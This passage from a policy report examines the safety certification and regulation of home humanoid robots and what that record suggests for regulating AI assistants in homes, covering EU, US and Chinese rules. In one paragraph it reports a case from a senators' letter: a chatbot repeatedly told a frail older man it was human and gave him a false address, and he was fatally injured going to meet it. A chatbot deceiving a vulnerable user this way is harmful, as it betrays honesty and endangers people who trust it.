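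Eide and Holt wrote in September 2026 that 1X was already shipping NEO, so some customers may have one, but there is no reliable public count. Even the figures for humanoids of all kinds are rough. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports an estimate by LinkerBot's founder, Alex Zhou, that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were doing work. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

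| Robot | Position in late 2026 | Public evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|
| NEO (1X) | 10,000 booked, number delivered unclear | Maker's account of its light, soft design |
| Figure's humanoids | Company is aiming for homes, number there unclear | Disputed in a lawsuit |
| CLOiD (LG) | Not yet on the market | Pilot certification planned |
| UWORLD U1 (UBTech) | Over 13,000 pre-orders, deliveries due from September | Unclear |
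| Optimus (Tesla) | Customer deliveries planned for late 2027 | None needed yet for home use |

NEO also depends on people. Fortune (2025) reports that the robot did none of its tasks by itself when a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it in 2025. For a complicated job such as cleaning a bathroom, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body. A year later, the Russian technology magazine Computerra still described NEO as a $20,000 robot run by a remote operator.

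A remote operator can recognise a danger that the model misses, which makes early use safer. But the operator can't feel what the robot is touching as well as someone in the room could, and the internet connection may drop at a dangerous moment. Remote help also takes many workers. If 10,000 robots each needed an hour of help a day, 1X would need over 1,400 operators, each working seven hours a day. These operators see inside people's homes. 1X offers no-go zones and can blur faces, which would reduce the risk of another leak like the one from Roomba's test homes, but neither feature protects privacy much when someone needs the robot's help in the bathroom.

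The Chinese company UBTech is selling a humanoid robot, the U1, for emotional companionship. The household versions cost 119,800 yuan (about $17,600) and 169,800 yuan. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that pre-orders were more than ten times the number of full-size humanoids the company sold in 2025. Days after the launch, two Chinese industry groups issued a voluntary initiative on the ethics of such robots.

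Some delays come from engineering problems rather than safety rules. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Elon Musk blamed the Optimus delay on the robot's hands, durability and AI. Like the designers of Wakamaru, Tesla's engineers are still trying to build a robot that can do the job.

### Who has certified them?

Neither 1X nor Figure appears to have announced a certificate for a home humanoid under ISO 13482 or its American counterpart, UL 3300. Some makers advertise other approvals. AAP's *World's First*, a company press release, announces "full CE certification" for a humanoid from AiMOGA. Most machinery can carry the CE mark on the maker's own declaration. AiMOGA's tests may have been thorough, but they concerned a robot that greets customers in car dealerships, not one used in homes.

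LG has gone furthest in involving an outside body before launch. *가전은 놓고 쓰지만 로봇은 돌아다닌다...LG전자, ‘안전 검증’ 나선다* (전, 2026) reports that LG signed an agreement on 13 November 2026 with South Korea's public robot institute, the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement. The institute will assess CLOiD and other LG humanoids under a pilot safety certification. LG will help build the testing system at the institute's humanoid certification centre and work with the institute on national and international standards. The company plans to unveil a two-legged robot in early 2027.

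Like Japan's project of 2009 to 2014, this gives the testers real machines to learn from. But it lets a large company shape the tests that its smaller rivals will later have to pass. The institute could reduce this problem by publishing its test methods and pass marks. LG plans to seek certification but has not yet received it.

### The lawsuit against Figure

The most serious public dispute about humanoid safety involves Figure, an American company valued at $39 billion in September 2025. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued it in a federal court in California that November. He claims Figure rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to get a robot to market quickly, then fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

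Gruendel says that Figure's robots were strong enough to break a person's skull. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises his claim as impact forces more than twice those needed to cause a fracture. Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. According to Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint links these dangers to a rush to put the robots in households.

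Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false. Both sides have a lot of money at stake, and neither account should be treated as established.

Any arm that can carry heavy boxes quickly could probably injure someone's head, so the force measurements don't settle whether the robot is safe, even if they are right. It matters more whether something reliably limits the arm's speed and force when a person is near. A risk assessment under ISO 13482 would have to establish this, and an outside certifier could check the finding. Without outside certification, the public may learn about a disagreement between a safety engineer and his employer only if one of them goes to court.

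### Safety standards and performance standards

Several documents sound as if they cover the same ground but do quite different jobs:

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Draft | Safety of industrial mobile robots that must actively balance |
| UL 3300 | Published | Safety of service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots |
| IEC 63310 | Published 2025 | Mainly the performance of robots that assist older people at home |

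ISO 25785-1 addresses how to stop a robot that would fall without power. Eide and Holt list it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts can still change a lot. It is for industrial robots, so a maker of home humanoids could borrow its methods but couldn't simply claim that the standard covers a home robot.

UL 3300 is closer to what a home robot needs. According to ANSI (2025), the American standards institute, it covers the safety of the robotic function and is used alongside whatever standard applies to the product's other functions. A robot that heats food, for example, would also have to meet the rules for heating appliances. UL Solutions, a testing company, offers certification under both UL 3300 and ISO 13482, so makers can already buy an outside assessment. The second edition of ISO 13482, still unpublished, should also suit home robots better than the first.

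China led the work on IEC 63310. *China lidera el esfuerzo mundial de desarrollo de estándar internacional* (Morales, 2025) relays a Xinhua report that lists the standard's subjects as accessibility, reliability, energy use, noise, health monitoring, communication, help with activities and data management. Some of these affect safety, since an unreliable health monitor can miss an emergency. But a robot could be quiet, efficient and easy to use and still fall on its owner, so a certificate under IEC 63310 would not prove that it is physically safe.

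Research is similarly uneven across topics. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, with much less on cyber security, standards and social effects. The review also found that standards lagged behind the technology.

### China's household trials

China is also gathering evidence from homes. In June 2025 its industry and civil affairs ministries announced a pilot programme for eldercare robots that will run until 2027. Developers that choose to test in private homes must place robots in at least 200 households for at least six months. Six months is far longer than most Japanese trials, and long enough to show whether families stop using a robot once the novelty wears off.

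The trials are still too small to rule out rare injuries. Two hundred robots used daily for 180 days provide 36,000 robot-days. Even if nobody were seriously hurt, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one serious injury per 12,000 robot-days, by the same rule of thumb as for Honda's walking aid. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, that would mean about 300 serious injuries a year. The trials could be much more useful if every developer had to report falls, near misses and remote interventions in the same format, and if the ministries published the totals.

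### What European law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (EU 2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It is one of the first product-safety laws with specific rules for machine learning.

The strictest rule applies to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping. An outside body must assess these systems, because the maker can't declare conformity itself, even if it follows a published standard. The assessment covers only the learned safety system, not the whole robot.

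Other requirements apply to self-evolving machines more broadly:

- The risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way its maker intended.
- The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

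The rule about a defined task fits a warehouse robot well but is awkward for one sold as able to do nearly anything. The regulation also requires makers to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, which would help an investigator find out which version a robot was running when it hurt someone.

It is unclear how much of this will apply to home humanoids. A model that was trained in the factory and never changes afterwards may not count as "self-evolving". The regulation also excludes household appliances for domestic use that are covered by EU radio or low-voltage rules. The maker of a Wi-Fi-connected robot that does chores might argue that it falls under this exclusion, but the maker of a lifting robot for care homes would have a much weaker case.

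The AI Act originally treated AI as high-risk if it was a safety component of machinery that needed an outside assessment, so the maker of a protective stop that runs on a learned model would have had to satisfy both the Act and the machinery rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to the part of the Act's product list where the high-risk duties don't apply directly. The European Commission can instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules.

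Makers gain one set of rules and one assessment, but protection now depends on what the Commission adds and when. Little has changed in the short run, because the same amendment postponed the high-risk duties for AI in products to August 2028.

### A simple safety layer around a learned controller

The Machinery Regulation gives makers a good reason to keep machine learning out of their safety functions. In a common design, the trained model proposes each movement, and a much simpler program checks it and then allows it, slows it down or replaces it with a safe one. Engineers can specify and test the simpler program in the traditional way, even though nobody can fully check the model.

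For example, the layer could make sure that the robot can always stop before it reaches a person. A robot moving at speed v, with reaction time t and braking rate a, needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. At 0.8 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.08 + 0.16, or 0.24 metres. At twice the speed it needs 0.80 metres, so the layer would block a command to move at 1.6 metres per second when someone is half a metre away, regardless of how the model produced that command.

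This also makes updates easier. If 1X or LG changed only the model, the layer would enforce the same limits, and an assessor might not need to repeat the whole certification. The layer can limit a remote operator's commands in the same way.

But the safety layer depends on accurate information about where the person is. Camera systems usually use machine learning to detect people, so relying on that detection puts machine learning back inside the safety function. A maker could use a laser scanner or touch sensors instead, but a scanner may miss a hand under a blanket, and touch sensors may react only after contact.

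The replacement movement can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi in San Francisco that misjudged a collision and pulled over when it should have stayed still, dragging a pedestrian along the street. Pulling over is normally safe, as is sitting down for a humanoid, but a humanoid that sits down could hurt a toddler behind it.

The largest gap is harm that involves no dangerous movement. A robot could slowly and gently hand someone the wrong pills, put bleach in a drinking glass, leave a pan on the stove or open the door to a thief, all within the speed and force limits. The safety layer also wouldn't detect if the robot failed to call for help, showed a stranger its camera feed or made a lonely person dependent on it. A more useful robot can cause more of these harms because it handles more of the household's affairs.

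Eide and Holt propose that each permission cover one robot, one kind of task and one site. In their example, a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin. The robot should decline, call a nurse and record the request, even if it is physically able to fetch the syringe. Evidence from a care home wouldn't count towards permission in a private house, and a robot that helps someone physically would always need live supervision.

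This is a sensible way to divide up an open-ended machine, but it would be laborious for families, who have no safety manager to grant permissions. The proposed pass mark is also weak. To qualify for one level of autonomy in care homes, a robot would need to complete 400 supervised hours with at most one intervention (0.25 per 100 hours). If interventions happen at random, a robot whose true intervention rate is twice the limit would still pass about 41% of the time. Eide and Holt, whose company developed the scheme, acknowledge that nobody has yet tested these thresholds.

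## What does this record suggest for regulating AI assistants in homes?

People can ask a general-purpose AI assistant to do many kinds of task, so it has no single intended use. It might run on a phone or a smart speaker. Like a care robot, it can end up in the home of someone frail, confused or lonely, where no employer maintains it and no safety inspector visits. The record of care robots is a good guide to what goes unnoticed in such homes, but it is much less useful for judging what harm an assistant might do.

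Care robots mostly endanger people by dropping, squeezing or tripping them. An assistant can harm someone through bad advice, emotional attachment, leaked secrets or actions it takes online, none of which force limits or crash tests would prevent. In a letter to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) describe a 76-year-old man who was fatally injured on his way to meet a chatbot he believed was a real person. A stroke had reduced his ability to focus, and the chatbot had repeatedly told him it was human and given him a false address.

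A physical body may still make a difference. Axelsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people disclosed more to a wellbeing robot than to a smart speaker, and only the robot improved their mood. Studies of companion robots may therefore overstate how attached people become to a voice assistant. But assistants now hold much better conversations than older smart speakers did, so the difference may have shrunk.

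Assistants also spread and change much faster than robots. A company can use an app to put an assistant in a million homes and update it every week. Safety work is also cheaper per user. Work costing 50 million yen would add 5 yen per user if spread over ten million users.

Evidence can build up quickly too. Suppose a million older people each get four medicine reminders a day. If one reminder in 100,000 is wrong, that makes 40 wrong reminders a day. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Honda's walking aid, 300,000 reminders without an error would rule out an error rate much above 1 in 100,000. A million users would produce that many reminders in under two hours, but somebody would have to check whether they were right.

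### An assistant that handles medicines and the front door

Imagine that a woman of 84 lives alone with an assistant that reminds her to take her tablets, orders refills and controls the lock on her front door. It also chats with her. Existing rules cover parts of this:

| Function | Main protection | What falls between the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine reminders | Medical-device law, if the maker claims a medical purpose | An outdated reminder from an assistant sold as a convenience |
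| Refills | Security rules for her account, and the pharmacist's own checks | An order that the assistant forgets to place |
| Door lock | In Europe, security rules for both the assistant and the lock | Opening the door to a plausible stranger when nobody has hacked anything |
| Conversation | In some US states, companion-chatbot laws | An adult who becomes dependent on the assistant |

The European Union's new liability law could help her family claim compensation for defective software, but only after she has been harmed. The AI Act's high-risk duties might apply if the reminders were part of a medical device that needed outside review.

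The most detailed rules cover security. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected products, which makers must meet in full from December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) defines a category of "smart home general purpose virtual assistants". These are internet-connected products that respond to requests in ordinary language by giving access to other services or controlling devices in the home. They include smart speakers and standalone assistants. Smart door locks are in a separate category.

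Both categories count as "important" products, which face stricter assessment than most. A maker can assess its own product if it fully applies a recognised European standard. Otherwise, an outside body generally has to assess it.

A product's "core functionality" decides its category. A smartphone contains an operating system, for example, but the Commission doesn't generally treat it as one. By the same logic, a chatbot that people use mainly for writing and answering questions might fall outside the assistant category even if it can unlock the woman's door. It would still have to meet the Act's basic security requirements, but its maker could assess it without following a recognised standard. Two products with the same control over a lock could therefore face different checks.

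*Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), a draft standard from ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, comes closer to regulating individual functions. It requires access controls on most functions "whose use can cause harm", including harm to safety or privacy. A function that controls another device takes on the impact class of the function it controls, so a lock can require stronger checks than a lamp. The assistant may grant only the permissions its intended purpose needs. In August 2026 ETSI opened the approval process for 17 standards under the Act, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act*.

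These rules are about security, so they deal well with a burglar who steals the woman's password but don't cover an assistant that keeps reminding her to take her old dose after her doctor has halved it.

### Companion-chatbot laws and the FTC

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts voice-assistant speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce responses likely to stir emotion. A speaker that only announces "time for your tablet" should be exempt, but one that remembers its user's late husband and asks how she is coping probably isn't.

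The operator must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would think it was human. This test does little for someone with dementia, who may mistake the chatbot for a human when a reasonable person wouldn't. Users known to be children get extra protection that older people don't, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

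Other states have followed, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists eleven with such laws by mid-2026. Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that they go further than California's by addressing designs that keep people engaged.

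The FTC, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, has also concentrated on children. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they limit harm from their companion chatbots. It asked for separate information on several younger age groups but put everyone aged 25 or over in a single group. Scott and Gillibrand, who lead the Senate's committee on ageing, asked the agency in February 2026 to look specifically at older and disabled people.

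The FTC's later inquiries concern particular companies. In September 2026, Walker reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) that the agency was investigating both firms amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) that the agency then subpoenaed them over possible harm to consumers. The inquiries may reveal a lot about how the companies handle incidents, but they examine products already in use and don't set a minimum standard for a medicine reminder.

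The robot record suggests five ways to fill these gaps, some much better supported than others.

### Assure specific functions

Nobody can test everything an assistant might do, but an assessor could test the few functions that might cause serious, lasting harm. To test a medicine reminder, for example, the assessor could enter 1,000 prescription changes and check that the reminders match each new prescription.

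The record of robot mowers supports this approach, because their standard has a test for each known danger, while makers of care robots had to work out many tests themselves. A certificate for a whole assistant would be even worse, because it would have to be based on a purpose as vague as "help around the house".

The approach assumes that a function tested alone behaves the same way alongside the others, which is doubtful for an assistant. The woman's refill service and door lock might each pass their tests and still fail together. After ordering her tablets, the assistant might open the door to a man who claims to be delivering them. The number of pairs to test also grows quickly, from three with three functions to 190 with 20. One model may also run all the functions, so an update meant to improve conversation could change how the assistant handles medicines.

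Testing assistants one function at a time is still worthwhile, especially if each risky function runs as a separate program that the assistant can call but not change. Testers could then also check common combinations of functions, starting with any that involve money, medicines or the door.

### Limit what the assistant can do

Restricting an assistant's permissions can limit the harm it does, much as weak motors did for Mitsubishi's home robot Wakamaru, so that safety doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement. The woman's assistant could lock the door by itself but need a code from her or a carer to unlock it. It could reorder only the medicine her doctor had prescribed, up to a month's supply, and be unable to change a dose. Ordinary software outside the model would enforce these limits, so they would hold even if somebody tricked the model.

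Limiting what an assistant can do works only if every dangerous action passes through a point that engineers can control. They can control its access to locks and orders, but an assistant with no permissions at all can still tell someone to take twice as many tablets. A weak motor limits the harm a robot can do, but speech has no equivalent safeguard, so limits on permissions do little to reduce the risks of bad advice and attachment.

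Strict limits can also shut out the person they protect. ETSI's draft gives the example of 10,000 possible codes, as with a four-digit PIN, and an hour's wait after three wrong attempts. An intruder could make about 72 guesses a day, with a 0.7% chance of success. That passes the draft's basic level, which allows 1% over a day. The next level allows only 0.1% over a month, in which the intruder could make about 2,160 guesses:

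| PIN length | Chance of a correct guess in a month |
|---|---|
| 4 digits | 22% |
| 6 digits | 0.2% |
| 7 digits | 0.02% |

The woman would have to remember seven digits or wait longer after mistakes. Voice recognition would spare her the PIN, but at this level the draft lets it reject the rightful user one time in ten. If she used it five times a day, it could reject her about every other day, and perhaps more often when she had a cold. If she had fallen and an ambulance crew was outside, the limit could be dangerous, so someone she trusts would need a way to override it.

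### Tie public payment to evidence of benefit

A public care scheme that buys AI assistants can demand proof that they help. This works only if the benefit can be measured and the scheme's decision affects who uses the product.

The first assumption is well supported. Japan's expert panel asked which people and drugs a medicine dispenser suited, and a payer could ask the same about a reminder service. In Kanagawa, closer analysis eliminated most of the apparent time savings from bed sensors, so a payer that accepted the first figure could have wasted a lot of money. Scott and Gillibrand cite research suggesting that AI may help older people take their medicines and live independently, so the benefit is plausible enough to test. A scheme could make half its applicants wait six months, as in the trial suggested earlier for companion robots, and compare the two groups' missed doses and hospital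 visits.

The second assumption is much weaker. The senators also cite a poll in which about 55% of Americans aged 50 and over had used AI by voice or text. The woman may already have the assistant on her phone, whether or not her insurer approves of it. A strict payer can also refuse to cover something useful, as Medicare arguably did with the iBOT's stair-climbing function.

Weekly updates would also complicate the trial, because the assistant would change about 26 times in six months. A payer could ask for continuing results instead of a single study. Even so, applying this lesson would protect public budgets better than it would protect users.

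### Require incident reports from homes

This lesson has the strongest support in the robot record, mainly because information on falls and other accidents was so often missing.

The Cyber Resilience Act shows that fast reporting is possible. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents, and the duty covers products already on sale. But makers would not have to report an outdated medicine reminder under these rules, because it is neither a security flaw nor an attack. California will require annual reports from July 2027, but these will only count how often a chatbot referred someone to a crisis service and will leave out how often it hurt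 someone.

Europe's general duty to report deaths and serious injuries depends on the maker hearing about them, which is less likely with an assistant than with a robot. A family will probably notice if a robot crushes an older relative's hand, but they may blame old age if she becomes confused after an assistant tells her to take the wrong dose of a medicine.

Privacy is the most serious objection. Investigators might want recordings of what people say in their kitchens and bedrooms, and a company forced to keep them would have more to leak. Much of this problem would go away under a narrow duty to report any case where the assistant opened the door to the wrong person, gave the wrong drug or dose, or failed to call for help. Each report would include the software version but not the conversation. For serious accidents, Winfield and Studley point to a draft specification for an "ethical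 black box", a data recorder for social robots. An assistant could keep a similar record in the home, to be released only with the user's or family's consent.

### Plan for the end of the service

If the company that makes the woman's assistant closed, the assistant could fail less noticeably than the children's robot Moxie did. She might assume she had no tablets to take if the reminders stopped.

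Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, generally requires makers to handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. A maker that is closing down must tell the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users, but it doesn't have to keep the service running. ETSI's draft adds that time-sensitive functions must keep working offline if they don't need a network. The assistant must also warn the user when a loss of power or connection stops one of the more important ones.

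A duty to keep every service going would be hard to enforce against a bankrupt company, and it might keep an old and unsafe model in use. Requiring a large financial guarantee would favour rich companies over new ones.

An orderly shutdown is much cheaper. At the earlier illustrative running cost of $5 a month for a companion robot, keeping the service on for three months' notice would cost $15 per user, which a company could set aside when someone signs up. The lock should work with an ordinary key, and the woman should be able to print her medicine schedule or move it to another service. None of this would replace her conversations with the assistant if she had come to depend on them. Notice would at least give her family time to explain the shutdown, though she may not remember if she has dementia.

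### Would certification before sale delay useful help?

Opponents of certification before sale can point out that it would delay assistants that might help people who are missing doses of medication today. If an assessment took three months and the maker released weekly updates, the certificate would cover a version about 13 updates old by the time it was issued, unless the maker held back updates, including safety fixes. Small companies would probably struggle most, as they did with ISO 13482.

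Supporters of certification might reply that there is little sign it held up useful care robots, but that may be because so few homes wanted them. Many people already want AI assistants, so a similar delay could do far more harm.

It would be better for regulators to certify only functions such as unlocking doors or changing medication doses, and to let companies sell the rest without waiting for certification. The Cyber Resilience Act already partly does this for security, and its self-assessment route should keep delays short for makers that follow a recognised standard.

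The effect of a delay also depends on how many errors an assistant would prevent and how many it would cause, and nobody has those figures. Suppose an assistant with a million users prevents 1,000 serious medicine errors a year and causes 100. Delaying it by a year would result in 900 more errors. If it instead causes 1,200, the delay would result in 200 fewer errors.

A staged release could help settle this. In a month, 10,000 users with four reminders a day would receive 1.2 million reminders. If checks found none of them wrong, the true error rate would probably be below 1 in 400,000. The company could then expand to more homes and repeat the check on a small group whenever an update changed how the assistant handled medicines. The first stage would still be too small and too short to reveal rare injuries or slow-growing dependence, so incident reporting would have to continue after the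 wider launch.
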